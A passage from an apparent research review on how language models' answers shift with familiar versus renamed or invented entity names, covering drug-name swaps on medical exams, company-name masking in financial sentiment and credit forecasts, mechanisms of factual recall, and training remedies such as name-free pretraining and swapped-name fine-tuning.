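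Gallifant and colleagues suspect that memorised exam questions also contributed. They found that 99% of MedQA test questions and 34% of MedMCQA test questions overlapped with Dolma. But scores fell less on MedQA than on MedMCQA, the opposite of what we would expect if a brand name simply broke the link to a memorised question. Llama-3-70B, for example, lost 2.4 points on MedQA and 11.5 on MedMCQA. Perhaps a model can still recognise a well-memorised question with one word changed. MedQA questions also tend to describe a patient at length, which gives a model other clues to the answer.

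Fine-tuning may make the problem worse. One fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B that ranked highly on a medical leaderboard scored 85% with the original names and 70% with brand names, while the ordinary version fell only from 60% to 53%. The larger drop could mean that fine-tuning taught the model particular exam questions.

### Guessing what a drug is from its name

A model can also guess from a drug's name when it doesn't know the drug. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, asked eight small or older models about 220 traditional Chinese medicines. For Saiga Horn Capsules, one specialised medical model listed only saiga horn, though the capsules have nine other ingredients. Models also defaulted to common herbs. Liquorice is in 55 of the 220 medicines, but one model listed it for 153.

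The researchers also showed the models lists of ingredients, half of them wrong, and asked whether each list was right. Most models scored close to 50%, but several of them answered "yes" every time, so this result is better evidence of a tendency to agree than of reliance on names. When a search system supplied pages from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia, the score of one of these models rose from 50% to 82%, although it still accepted 39 of the 110 wrong lists. The evidence that models guess from the name consists of examples without a count, so it does not establish how common such guessing is.

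*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, infer a drug's type from its name. Western drug names often have standard endings that show the type of drug, such as "-cillin" for antibiotics related to penicillin. The researchers attached real endings to made-up beginnings, as in "dimicillin". The models treated these invented names as real drugs of the matching type more often than they did entirely made-up names, such as "dimiglimto".

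For real drugs, Mo and colleagues estimated how much of a model's answer came from the ending. Let $p_{\text{real}}$ be the probability a model gives to the right definition of the real drug, $p_{\text{ending}}$ the probability when only the ending is real, and $p_{\text{invented}}$ the probability when the whole name is made up. Averaged over ten sets of made-up names,

$$\text{affix score} = \frac{p_{\text{ending}} - p_{\text{invented}}}{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{invented}}}.$$

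Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The score is then 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88, so the ending alone accounts for most of what the model appeared to know about the drug.

Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports results for 653 drugs in three open models. Olmo 3 showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51% to 59% of the drugs, depending on which of two kinds of question was used, and seemed to rely mainly on the name's ending for another 12% to 18%. Rarer drugs tended to have higher affix scores on the multiple-choice questions, though the correlation was weak.

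A model that infers a drug's type from its name could probably identify the type of a new antibiotic ending in "-cillin" without having seen it before. But it may then fill in details from a related drug. Olmo 3, for instance, attributed the mechanism of naphazoline to antazoline.

### Which of these effects come from memorised entities?

The sizes of the effects are not strictly comparable, because the tests used different models and some problems were much harder than others. The differences are still large:

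| Area | What changed | Effect | What the original words carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Names of people, places, foods and currencies | Little change in average accuracy | Almost nothing the problem requires |
| Code | Two built-in functions exchanged | 0–18% correct, where guessing gives 50% (models up to early 2023) | A fixed meaning in Python |
| Planning | Words for actions and relations | QwQ-32B: 96% → 35%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 68% → 64% | Ordinary word meaning |
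| Medicine | Generic names to brand names | Average loss of about 4 points | Facts about a drug |

Renaming has the largest effects in code and planning, where no memorised entity is involved. These effects are evidence of a related weakness, in which a familiar meaning competes with a definition in the prompt, but they should not be taken as evidence that models over-rely on facts about people, companies or products. The small effects of changing first names in mathematics should not be either, because those names give a model no useful facts to remember.

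Only the medical tests involve entities in the relevant sense. In the tests with Chinese medicines and invented drugs, models use clues in the names, mostly when they know little or nothing about the drug itself. The brand-name swap does depend on memorised entities, but exam questions require models to use what they know about the drug. The fault is that models can use some of this knowledge more easily under one name than under another.

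## When is it right to use what a model knows about a name?

A model should use what it knows about a drug to answer a medical exam question, but it should answer a question about the terms of a contract from the contract alone. Many tasks are harder to classify. Suppose a company announces that it is cutting 10,000 jobs, and a lender asks a model whether the company is likely to have trouble repaying its debts. *Anonymization and Information Loss* uses an announcement of this kind to show why a company's identity matters. At a failing retailer the cuts are a sign of distress, but at a profitable technology company they may just raise profits. A model that knows something about the company can give a better answer, and a human analyst would use the same knowledge.

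If a lender asks only how many jobs a company is cutting, and the text says 10,000, the answer is the same whichever company it is, so an answer that changed with the name would show spurious reliance. Knowledge about a company can also be relevant but out of date. If a struggling retailer has recovered since the model's training data ended, using what the model remembers is reasonable in principle but makes the answer worse.

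Financial text is a useful test case because researchers can compare a model's reading with later share prices and credit ratings. They can hide the names, run the model again and see which reading better predicts those outcomes.

### Hindsight and distraction

Investors often test a trading strategy on old news to see what it would have earned. If a language model reads that news, it may already have learned what happened next. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, call this look-ahead bias and distinguish it from distraction, in which general knowledge of a company affects how the model interprets a text.

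In their example, a headline reports only that Google will announce its third-quarter 2019 results the next day, which is neither good nor bad news. A model that has memorised the poor results may label the headline bad, which is look-ahead bias. If it has memorised only that Google did well that year, it may label the headline good, which is distraction. Look-ahead bias disappears when the news is newer than the training data, but distraction can remain.

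Whether hindsight matters depends on the task. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened later. Hindsight would not change a figure copied from a 2007 article, but it might change a judgement of how optimistic a 2007 article about housing sounds, because a model that has learned about the 2008 financial crisis may judge the article to be less optimistic.

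Telling a model to forget does not stop it from using what it has memorised. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 98.0% of the time for quarters after 2010 that its training data covered, but only 40% of the time for quarters after its real knowledge cutoff, of which there were few.

### Headlines without company names

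Glasserman and Lin asked GPT-3.5 whether each of about 311,000 headlines was good or bad for a company's share price, or whether it was uncertain. They then replaced the company's name and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah" and asked again. An imaginary investor bought shares after good news, bet against them after bad news, and closed each position within about a day. The table shows the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percent), before trading costs:

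| Headlines | Period | Original names | Names hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies of all sizes | Within training data | 25.08 | 30.97 | +5.89 |
| Large companies | Within training data | 10.74 | 13.84 | +3.10 |
| Companies of all sizes | After training data | 16.32 | 11.09 | −5.23 |
| Large companies | After training data | 6.07 | 12.23 | +6.16 |

Only the difference for large companies within the training period was statistically significant at the 5% level. Glasserman and Lin reasoned that look-ahead bias can only raise returns, so distraction must have lowered them by more than look-ahead bias raised them. It makes sense that the effect was clearest for large companies, since GPT-3.5 had probably learned the most about them.

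One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 called this bad for Allergan's shares when the headline included the company's name, but good when the name was removed. The shares rose 6% at first, then fell 15% six months later when the deal collapsed. The model's error may have come from memorised information about the collapse, which reflected the later fall instead of the initial rise. Glasserman and Lin count this as distraction because their definition of look-ahead bias covers only what happened immediately after the headline.

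The lack of a significant difference after the training period is weak evidence that distraction had disappeared. That period had only 314 trading days, compared with about 1,700 before it, and for large companies the estimated advantage of hiding the name was bigger.

It is also unclear whether hiding names made GPT-3.5 better at judging headlines. For large companies within the training period, it made a right call on 17.1% of the original headlines and a wrong one on 16.2%. With the names hidden, these figures fell to 12.8% and 12.9%. About half of its calls were right either way, but it gave an uncertain answer more often when the names were hidden. Glasserman and Lin describe the model as overconfident with the names visible, which fits these figures better than the idea that names systematically pushed it towards wrong answers.

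A more direct way to check whether a name distracts a model is to compare its readings of the same text with and without the name. Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, had seven models rate about 10,000 passages from Japanese earnings reports on a scale from 1 to 5, with and without the company's name in the instructions. They report that roughly 10–20% of ratings changed, but their counts give 33% for GPT-3.5, 18% for GPT-4o and 12% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Nearly all the changes were of one point. The changes had no consistent relationship with later share prices, so the names affected the ratings without reliably making them better or worse. The test is imperfect because some passages could still name the company, as one about Nissan did, and the slight change in the instructions may have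 altered some ratings.

### Earnings calls after the cutoff

*Anonymization and Information Loss*, first released in November 2025 and later revised, reached a different result with longer texts: transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss their company's performance with investors. GPT-4o-mini read 2,488 transcripts dated after its knowledge cutoff and estimated the chance that S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within a year. The model could not have learned the outcomes in training, so hindsight cannot explain any advantage of the original text.

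The researchers made two anonymised versions of each transcript. A program made one by tagging names, dates and figures and replacing them with placeholders such as "ORG_1", and a language model made the other by masking and, if necessary, paraphrasing the text. The researchers then used a regression to measure how strongly each score predicted real downgrades. The coefficient was 0.061 for scores from the original transcripts, and 0.047 and 0.049 for scores from the anonymised ones.

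The anonymised scores could still contain something that the original scores missed. To check, the researchers put both into one regression. Let $D$ be 1 if a downgrade followed and 0 if not, $S_o$ the score from the original transcript and $S_m$ the score from the masked one:

$$D = a + \beta_o S_o + \beta_m S_m + \text{other company data} + \text{error}.$$

Each coefficient now measures what one score adds when the other is held constant. The original score's coefficient was 0.073. The masked score's was −0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the masked score added nothing detectable once the original was known. In a separate test of how share prices reacted to the calls, adding the original score reduced the masked score's coefficient from 2.331 to 0.775, so the masked score still contributed something.

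To find out why masking hurt, the researchers asked the model for its reasons under ten headings that S&P uses, such as liquidity and management. Each reason came with a quotation from the transcript and a risk score. Masking could change which passages the model quoted, or how it scored a passage it quoted both times. Let $V(e,s)$ be the share of the variation in downgrades that the reasons explain, with evidence $e$ and scoring $s$ each taken from the original ($o$) or masked ($m$) transcript. A Shapley decomposition averages the effect of changing the evidence over the two possible orders of change:

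$$\text{loss from evidence} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{[V(o,o) - V(m,o)] + [V(o,m) - V(m,m)]\big\}.$$

By this calculation, about 41% of the loss came from different evidence and 59% from different scoring of the same evidence. In the layoffs example, the first kind of loss would occur if the model no longer cited the job cuts, and the second if it cited them but scored them as too mild or too severe.

However, masking removed far more than the company's name. Figures, dates and the names of companies and executives all helped much more than places did when the researchers kept only one type of detail, but no single type restored the full accuracy. Some of the loss therefore came from missing figures that any reader would need, so it does not measure what the model knew about the company.

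The results by company size support the same conclusion. In the first version of the study, masking changed the model's reading more for small companies than for large ones. If masking mainly cut off stored knowledge, the effect should have been greater for large companies, since models have learned more about them. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o-mini depends more on the details in the transcript when it has learned little about the company.

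### Recognising the hidden company

A model can identify a company even when its name is hidden. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o earnings calls with the names, numbers, places and dates masked. It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and the correct quarter of 2018, from an excerpt about production delays, retail design centres and a large contract.

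Newer models recognise companies from shorter texts too. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) masked news about large American companies and asked models to choose the right company from four of similar size in the same sector. Commercial models released in October 2026 chose correctly 62% to 74% of the time, while guessing from how often each company was in the news was correct 28% of the time. Recognition is much harder when models see only numerical data with names and dates masked. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) reports that the right stock was among a model's top five guesses at most 10.2% of the time.

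A model that can name a company when asked may not use that knowledge while doing another task. When Dehkordi and colleagues restored the names for one of their commercial models, its forecasts did not improve. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, GPT-4o-mini could identify 67% of the companies after a tagging program had masked the transcripts, but only 9% after a language model had masked them. The second figure is low partly because the language-model method tests whether the company is still recognisable and, if it is, rewrites the transcript, for up to three rounds. Yet downgrades could be predicted about equally well from both versions. If the company's identity had been the main information lost in masking, predictions should have been better from the tagged transcripts, where the company could usually be identified.

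Masking can also change the results very little. A method called entity neutering rewrites news articles until a separate model can no longer identify the company. An abstract published by the Universidad de Chile reports a test on more than 500,000 articles. For articles where the company stayed hidden, readings of the rewritten and original versions agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well. Those articles may be the ones whose meaning depends least on the company.

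### Why the results differ

Background knowledge about a company was a distraction in predicting how its share price would move after a headline, but it could be useful in predicting a credit downgrade within the next year. The share price already largely reflects what investors know about the company, so its reputation gives little help in predicting the move. A downgrade depends much more on the company's general condition.

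Text length may also matter. A headline contains little information, so a familiar name can easily prompt a guess. An earnings call averages about 9,000 tokens, and knowing the company can help a model interpret its many details. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because when *Anonymization and Information Loss* repeated its test on 52,716 headlines from after the cutoff, the original versions still had a small advantage.

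The models and the masking also differed. GPT-3.5 is older than GPT-4o-mini, and larger models may benefit more from the details. On the share-price test, masking lowered the coefficient by 21% for GPT-4o but only 6% for GPT-4o-mini. Glasserman and Lin also left most figures and other companies' names in place, so their masking removed less useful information.

The period matters because a model can have hindsight only about events in its training data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests for this by checking whether forecasts are better for texts the model is more likely to have seen in training. According to conference slides entitled *Discussion*, a typical increase in this likelihood strengthened the link between forecasts and returns by about 32% for headlines, and the link between forecasts and company investment by about 12% for earnings calls. Neither effect was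 significant after the training cutoff. By contrast, *Anonymization and Information Loss* found little sign of hindsight in its downgrade forecasts, so the size of the bias probably depends on the outcome being forecast.

### A bonus or a penalty?

The same uncertainty affects the familiarity gap. A model may do better with real names because it knows something useful about them (a bonus), and it may also do worse with invented names because their form confuses it (a penalty). Distraction lowers the score with real names, so a gap of zero could hide a bonus and a distraction of equal size.

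Supplying the missing knowledge can help separate the two. Let $A_{\text{facts}}$ be accuracy when the name is invented but the text includes the relevant background, for example that the company is a profitable technology firm. Then

$$A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{inv}} = (A_{\text{facts}} - A_{\text{inv}}) + (A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{facts}}).$$

Suppose a model scores 80% with real names, 70% with invented names, and 78% with invented names plus background text. Missing knowledge then accounts for at least 8 of the 10 points, provided the background text helped only by supplying that knowledge. The other 2 could come from a penalty for unfamiliar names or from useful facts that the text left out. None of the financial studies included this condition, but SynthWorlds tested something similar. Its gap disappeared once the models had all the documents they needed, so most of it came from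 what they already knew about the real names.

Any penalty for new names should depend on their form. For example, random strings lowered BERT's scores more than names from a database did. Any bonus for real names should depend on how much the model knows about the entity, and should shrink when the text already contains the relevant facts. That knowledge can still be useful when the text is unreliable. For example, it helped models resist false news passages.

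The right fix for a model's weaker performance on unfamiliar names depends on whether the question requires background knowledge. If a model cannot judge a new company's layoffs because it lacks background, the developer can supply it. But if a contract contains everything needed to answer a question and the model still does worse when the company is unfamiliar, more background should not be necessary, and the developer needs to improve how the model uses the text.

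## Why do familiar names change a model's answers?

A familiar name could change an answer because the model recalls the answer itself, background facts that help, or something that conflicts with the text. An unfamiliar name could also be harder to process. Knowing something about what happens inside a model when it reads a name makes these explanations easier to compare.

### How a model recalls a fact

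Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For every token, the model keeps a list of numbers called a representation, and each layer adds two updates to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step works on each token separately. In symbols,

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the representation of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention update and $m_i^{\ell}$ the feed-forward update. The model predicts the next word from the final representation of the last token.

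Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They describe three steps:

1. The model combines the name's tokens at the last one ("Music"), and feed-forward steps in the early and middle layers add facts related to the entity.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the end of the prompt.
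3. In the upper layers, attention moves the matching fact ("Apple") from the name to the end of the prompt.

When researchers blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name in the model's middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. They also converted the name's representation into its 50 closest words. In the upper layers, nearly half were related to the entity, such as "NFL" and "quarterback" for Joe Montana. Switching off early feed-forward steps in GPT-2 removed about 88% of the related words, while switching off attention removed less than 30%.

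The third step is less certain. In GPT-2, an attention update pointed to the final answer in 68% of the statements, so the model may produce the answer differently in the rest. The study also included only statements that the models completed correctly, so it does not show what happens when recall fails.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the same pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen-based models early attention seemed to matter more than the feed-forward steps. One of their two ways of disabling attention in the Qwen-based models had little effect, which they blame on the method, so it is less certain where those models recall facts.

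Recall can also bring up irrelevant facts. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that several mechanisms add their contributions to the answer. Some attention heads, the units that make up an attention step, respond mainly to the entity and others mainly to the relation. Heads that respond to the entity can contribute one of its attributes that the prompt didn't ask about. A famous name could distract a model in this way, though the experiments used simple factual prompts, not passages.

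### Copying and recall compete

When the answer is in the context, the model can copy it. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) attributes this to induction, a learned mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and repeats what followed it. If a prompt contains the statement that London is the capital of Poland, followed by a question about Poland's capital, induction makes the answer "London" more likely, while recall of memorised facts makes "Warsaw" more likely.

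Researchers can change how often a model recalls a memorised answer rather than copying one from the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced an earlier finding that strengthening or weakening certain attention heads changes how often a model gives the true answer instead of the one in the prompt. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes a study that fine-tuned models to choose between memory and the prompt, and found that adjusting a single direction in one layer shifted the balance between them. The paper also reports that copying is easier to induce than recall.

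These heads do not have fixed roles, however. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) compared one-sentence false statements with longer, coherent false passages. Half of the heads that most favoured the context in the short version favoured memory in the long one. The competition between context and memory is well supported, but findings about which heads are involved may apply only to one kind of prompt.

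The choice between the stored and stated answers seems to emerge late in the network. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the representation at the end of the prompt into words after every layer, and the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This fits the account in which the recalled fact reaches the end of the prompt in the upper layers.

Models are less likely to follow the context when it conflicts with a well-known fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examined cases where both stored knowledge and the context could influence the answer, for instance because the model had already committed to its own answer. A Llama model followed the context 84.6% of the time when its stored knowledge was weak and 53.8% when it was strong. The other four models showed the same tendency.

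### Signals for known and unknown names

Some models have internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these signals in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

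One feature was active mostly for known entities of all four types, and another mostly for unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active for "Michael Joordan" but not for "Michael Jordan". It was also active more often for songs released after the models' cutoff, so the signal applies to new entities as well as obscure ones.

When the researchers amplified the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Amplifying the known-entity feature made it invent details about a player who did not exist. The unknown-entity feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which would interfere with recall. The effects on answering were weaker in the two larger models.

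But these changes were far larger than any that occur in ordinary text. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and again found a strong effect. The share of questions the model declined rose from 33% to 79%. When they set the unknown-entity feature to a high value that it reaches naturally, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

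Researchers also copied each feature's value between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Across 148 pairs, Gemma declined 41 more questions about unknown entities than about known ones. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown-entity questions into their known-entity partners made Gemma decline only 5 more of the known-entity questions. The feature tracks familiarity and can control the answer, but there is no good evidence that Gemma normally relies on it to decide whether to answer.

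Another of their tests gives better evidence about where a familiar name has its effect. They asked Gemma the same questions about an entity under its common name and under a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole representation from the end of the common name into the question with the alias raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known-entity feature lowered it by 0.2 points. Nearly all of the advantage was therefore present at the end of the name, in some part of the representation other than that feature.

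### How well do models represent rare names?

If rare names have poorer representations, models should be worse at telling them apart or recovering them. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the representations of an entity's different mentions formed a group separate from other entities in GPT-2, two Llama 2 models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 when one name could refer to several entities, and 0.66 to 0.8 when one entity had several names. The best layers were about a fifth of the way through the network.

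Poorer grouping was associated with less consistent answers. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B when organisations were founded and where they were headquartered, using each organisation's different names. The most common answer made up 71% of the answers when an organisation's names were similar, but only 39% when they varied a lot. Each group had only 20 organisations, and the more varied names may also have been rarer, so the test does not show that poor grouping caused the inconsistency.

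*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) tested whether a model could write out a whole name from the representation of its last token. The tests used Pythia and Phi models and names from the 1990s Reuters articles described earlier. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. In a control test with random three-token sequences, Phi-2 reproduced only 9%, so models evidently process names as units.

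A name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its length in tokens. But when Phi-2 could also see the original text, it reproduced 93% of the names. An incomplete representation of a rare name may therefore cause no trouble in a reading task, because the model can copy the name from the passage.

Frequency also affects which facts a model stores. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilae-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 small models on Wikipedia after marking which entity each mention referred to. The models answered up to 66% of questions about popular entities but only 7.4% of all questions. They were more likely to learn facts that appeared more often, but they both learned and forgot these facts at higher rates during training, which the researchers could not fully explain.

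### The same fact under another name

A model may have stored a fact and still fail to recall it under a different name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedirectQA to measure this. RedirectQA uses the alternative titles that Wikipedia redirects to an entity's main article, such as "NYT" for "The New York Times". The researchers asked 13 models, including Pythia, OLMo 2, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, about 14,672 facts under different names, without giving them any text to read.

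Every model sometimes gave a right answer under one name and a wrong one under another name for the same entity. Small changes in spelling did less harm than aliases and abbreviations. Pythia-12B named the same birthplace for "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee", but it identified David Guetta as a DJ under his own name and as an actor under his pseudonym, Jack Back. Larger models were often more consistent.

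In a preliminary test, Pythia-12B answered 7,106 questions correctly under the main name, but got 2,821 of these (40%) wrong under an alternative. Of the 7,383 it got wrong under the main name, it got 608 (8%) right under the alternative. Lucky guesses may account for some of the changes, but they don't explain why so many more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Some of what a model learns about an entity under one name is still available under others. In the models with public training data, accuracy rose with how often the training text mentioned an entity under any name, even after Nishida and colleagues accounted for how often the name in the question appeared. The correlations were weak, at about 0.2 or less, and the researchers did not examine how the names were connected inside the models.

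Pythia-12B was also poor at recognising that two names referred to the same entity, with a balanced accuracy of 52%, where guessing would give 50%. But the results with drug brand names suggest that recognising the link may not be enough.

### Four explanations of the familiarity gap

Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Direct recall of the answer | The gap comes mainly from questions the model can answer without the text. |
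| Help from background facts | The gap shrinks when the text supplies the missing background. |
| Weaker representations of rare names | Rare and invented names lower accuracy even when the text contains everything needed. |
| Competition between memory and context | Familiar names lower accuracy when the text contradicts what the model has stored, and famous names lower it most. |

Recent models rarely repeat the real-world answer when they misread an invented document, which is the main evidence against direct recall but does not rule it out. A model could recall the right answer for the real document but, with nothing to recall for the invented one, make an unrelated mistake. A better check would be to ask the real questions without the document and see whether the gap between real and invented documents appears only on the questions the model answers correctly. The case for direct recall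 is stronger for older fine-tuned models, because noisy training passages rewarded it.

Background facts best explain the large gaps in SynthWorlds when documents were missing. The account of factual recall suggests how these facts could help, since the representation of a familiar name already contains related facts by the time later layers use it. However, Geva and colleagues traced this only for single facts, not for questions that combine background knowledge with a passage.

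Weak representations could explain why random strings lowered BERT's performance more than ordinary unfamiliar names did, but not why frequent names made entailment judgements worse than rare ones did. The alias test by Che and Li shows that a name's representation matters for recalling facts. Because the test included no passage, it does not show that a weak representation causes reading errors.

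Competition explains the harm from frequent names, and perhaps the cases in SynthWorlds where models did better with invented names. But it would normally make the familiarity gap smaller.

No single explanation fits all of these results, and the cause of the smaller gap in MemoReason is unproven. The studies of models' internals mostly used short factual prompts and fairly small open models, so their findings may not apply to how the strongest current models read long documents. A useful experiment would apply Che and Li's copying method to paired documents, copying the representation of the real name into the invented version. If accuracy rose, the name's representation would be at least partly responsible for the gap.

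## Can training or prompting reduce the dependence?

Developers can try to reduce a model's reliance on names during pretraining, in later training, or through the prompt. Researchers usually test a remedy on the kind of change it was designed for, such as new names after training on swapped names. These tests don't show whether the remedy would also help when a fact about a familiar entity changes.

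### Pretraining without names

The most drastic remedy is to keep names out of pretraining. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (July 2026) does this with a tagging program that replaces each name, both in training and in use, with a placeholder made of its type and a number, such as PERSON184. Each name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document. The program leaves numbers and dates unchanged.

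The researchers trained models with 135 million to 3 billion weights from scratch. For each one they trained an ordinary model of the same design on the same text with the names left in, then fine-tuned both on each task. The table shows the scores of the models with 1.7 billion weights after 10 billion tokens of pretraining:

| Test | Ordinary | Knowledgeless |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
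| TriviaQA, with retrieved passages | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER (checking claims), with retrieved passages | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| LAMA (simple facts), closed-book | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD, closed-book | 24.7 | 1.1 |

The knowledgeless model lost nearly all its closed-book recall but made better use of retrieved text. It also declined to answer more often, on 19% of the Natural Questions items compared with 11% for the ordinary model. When both models could choose whether to search, it searched for 56% of these questions and the ordinary model for 41%. That is an improvement, but a model that has stored almost no facts should probably search nearly every time.

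Forgetting may not be the main reason for the gain. The researchers also pretrained a model on text in which random names of the same type replaced the real ones. This should also destroy most facts attached to names, yet the model scored only 38.1 on Natural Questions. The placeholders may help, because a knowledgeless model can answer by picking a placeholder from the passages, while an ordinary model has to spell out the name. Leaving the real names in at test time lowered the knowledgeless model's FEVER score from 93.8 to 89.6, which was still higher than the score of any matched ordinary model. But FEVER requires a verdict rather than a name, so this result does not show how much the placeholders help on the other two tests.

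Another experiment suggests that a model can benefit from placeholders without forgetting everything. The researchers continued an ordinary model's pretraining on text with placeholders. Its average on reading and fact-checking rose from 43.1 to 46.8, compared with 48.1 for a model trained with placeholders from the start. Its closed-book score fell only from 34.1 to 28.5. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the reading averages do not match the paper's separate scores for the same tests, and because the continued model had extra training.

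The study did not directly test changed facts or newly founded entities. Its closest test of conflicting information added irrelevant or misleading sentences to the passages. The ordinary model's score fell from 91.2 to 78.5, and the knowledgeless model's from 92.0 to 82.6. A new company should be no harder than a famous one, since both become placeholders, provided the tagging program recognises the new name. Some older taggers did much worse on later news. Even on the pretraining text, the program missed about 13% of names in a check of 50 documents.

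The models were also small, and none was trained on more than 20 billion tokens, far below the trillions used for current models. Each was fine-tuned for its task, whereas people mostly use current models without task-specific fine-tuning. Even with more training, a knowledgeless model would lack background on even a well-known company unless someone supplied it.

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) tries to avoid this drawback by moving facts into a database. The model looks up facts there during pretraining, and the training loss excludes the retrieved values, so training does less to make the model memorise them. The models performed competitively with much larger ones on standard benchmarks. Developers can edit the database when a fact changes or a new company appears, but this helps only if somebody keeps it up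 to date. The method also doesn't specify what the model should do when a contract contradicts the database.

### Masking whole names

In 2021, Yan and colleagues tried a milder change to pretraining. They continued pretraining SpanBERT, the most robust of their three models, for 8,000 steps before fine-tuning it on reading tests. In one version, they hid whole entity names and the model had to recover them from the surrounding text.

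The gains were small. On SearchQA with names from a database, the score rose from 57.9 to 59.3, and on TriviaQA with random strings it rose from 51.9 to 55.5. Some of the improvements could have been due to chance. On SQuAD the scores fell slightly, from 86.8 to 86.0 with the original names and from 84.9 to 84.3 with database names.

Yan and colleagues suggest that the extra practice made the model better at recognising entities. That would help with unfamiliar names, but it is no reason to expect less reliance on stored facts. Training a model to recover hidden names could even strengthen recall, because it can reward the model for remembering facts.

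### Training on swapped names

In relation extraction, developers can fine-tune a model on sentences whose names they have swapped for others of the same type. He and colleagues developed a version of this called MixDebias alongside DREB, their benchmark with replaced names. For each training sentence, the program draws new names from elsewhere in the training set and gives the model both versions. Let $P$ be the probabilities the model gives to the possible relations with the original names, and $P'$ its probabilities with the swapped ones. The training penalises the difference between them:

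$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\beta}{2}\left[D(P \,\|\, P') + D(P' \,\|\, P)\right], \qquad D(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_r P(r) \log \frac{P(r)}{P'(r)}.$$

The penalty is zero if the model gives the same probabilities before and after the swap, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. If the model gives "founder" a probability of 90% for Steve Jobs and Apple but only 60% after the swap, training brings the two probabilities closer together. A second part of the method gives less weight to sentences that the model seems to classify by their names.

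The gains on DREB were large, and the cost on the original data was at most about one point:

| Model and dataset | Original names | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| LUKE, TACRED | 70.8 → 69.9 | 44.4 → 62.4 |
| IRE, TACRED | 71.3 → 72.0 | 50.9 → 70.0 |
| LUKE, Re-TACRED | 88.9 → 88.0 | 39.4 → 77.7 |
| IRE, Re-TACRED | 87.4 → 87.3 | 46.3 → 82.2 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the penalty. Removing it lowered LUKE's score on the edited TACRED to 45.8, while removing the second part lowered the score only to 62.1.

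The test names came from Wikidata rather than the training set, so the models did learn to handle names beyond those used in the training swaps. But the test still swapped names, just as the training did. Training a model to ignore names also teaches it to ignore legitimate clues in them, such as a shared surname.

Swapping names without a penalty of this kind can do harm. Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, compared several kinds of training on general, financial and biomedical text. The table gives LUKE's F1 with the original names and then with replaced ones:

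| Training | General (TACRED) | Financial | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.1 → 63.8 | 75.0 → 73.4 | 56.9 → 51.8 |
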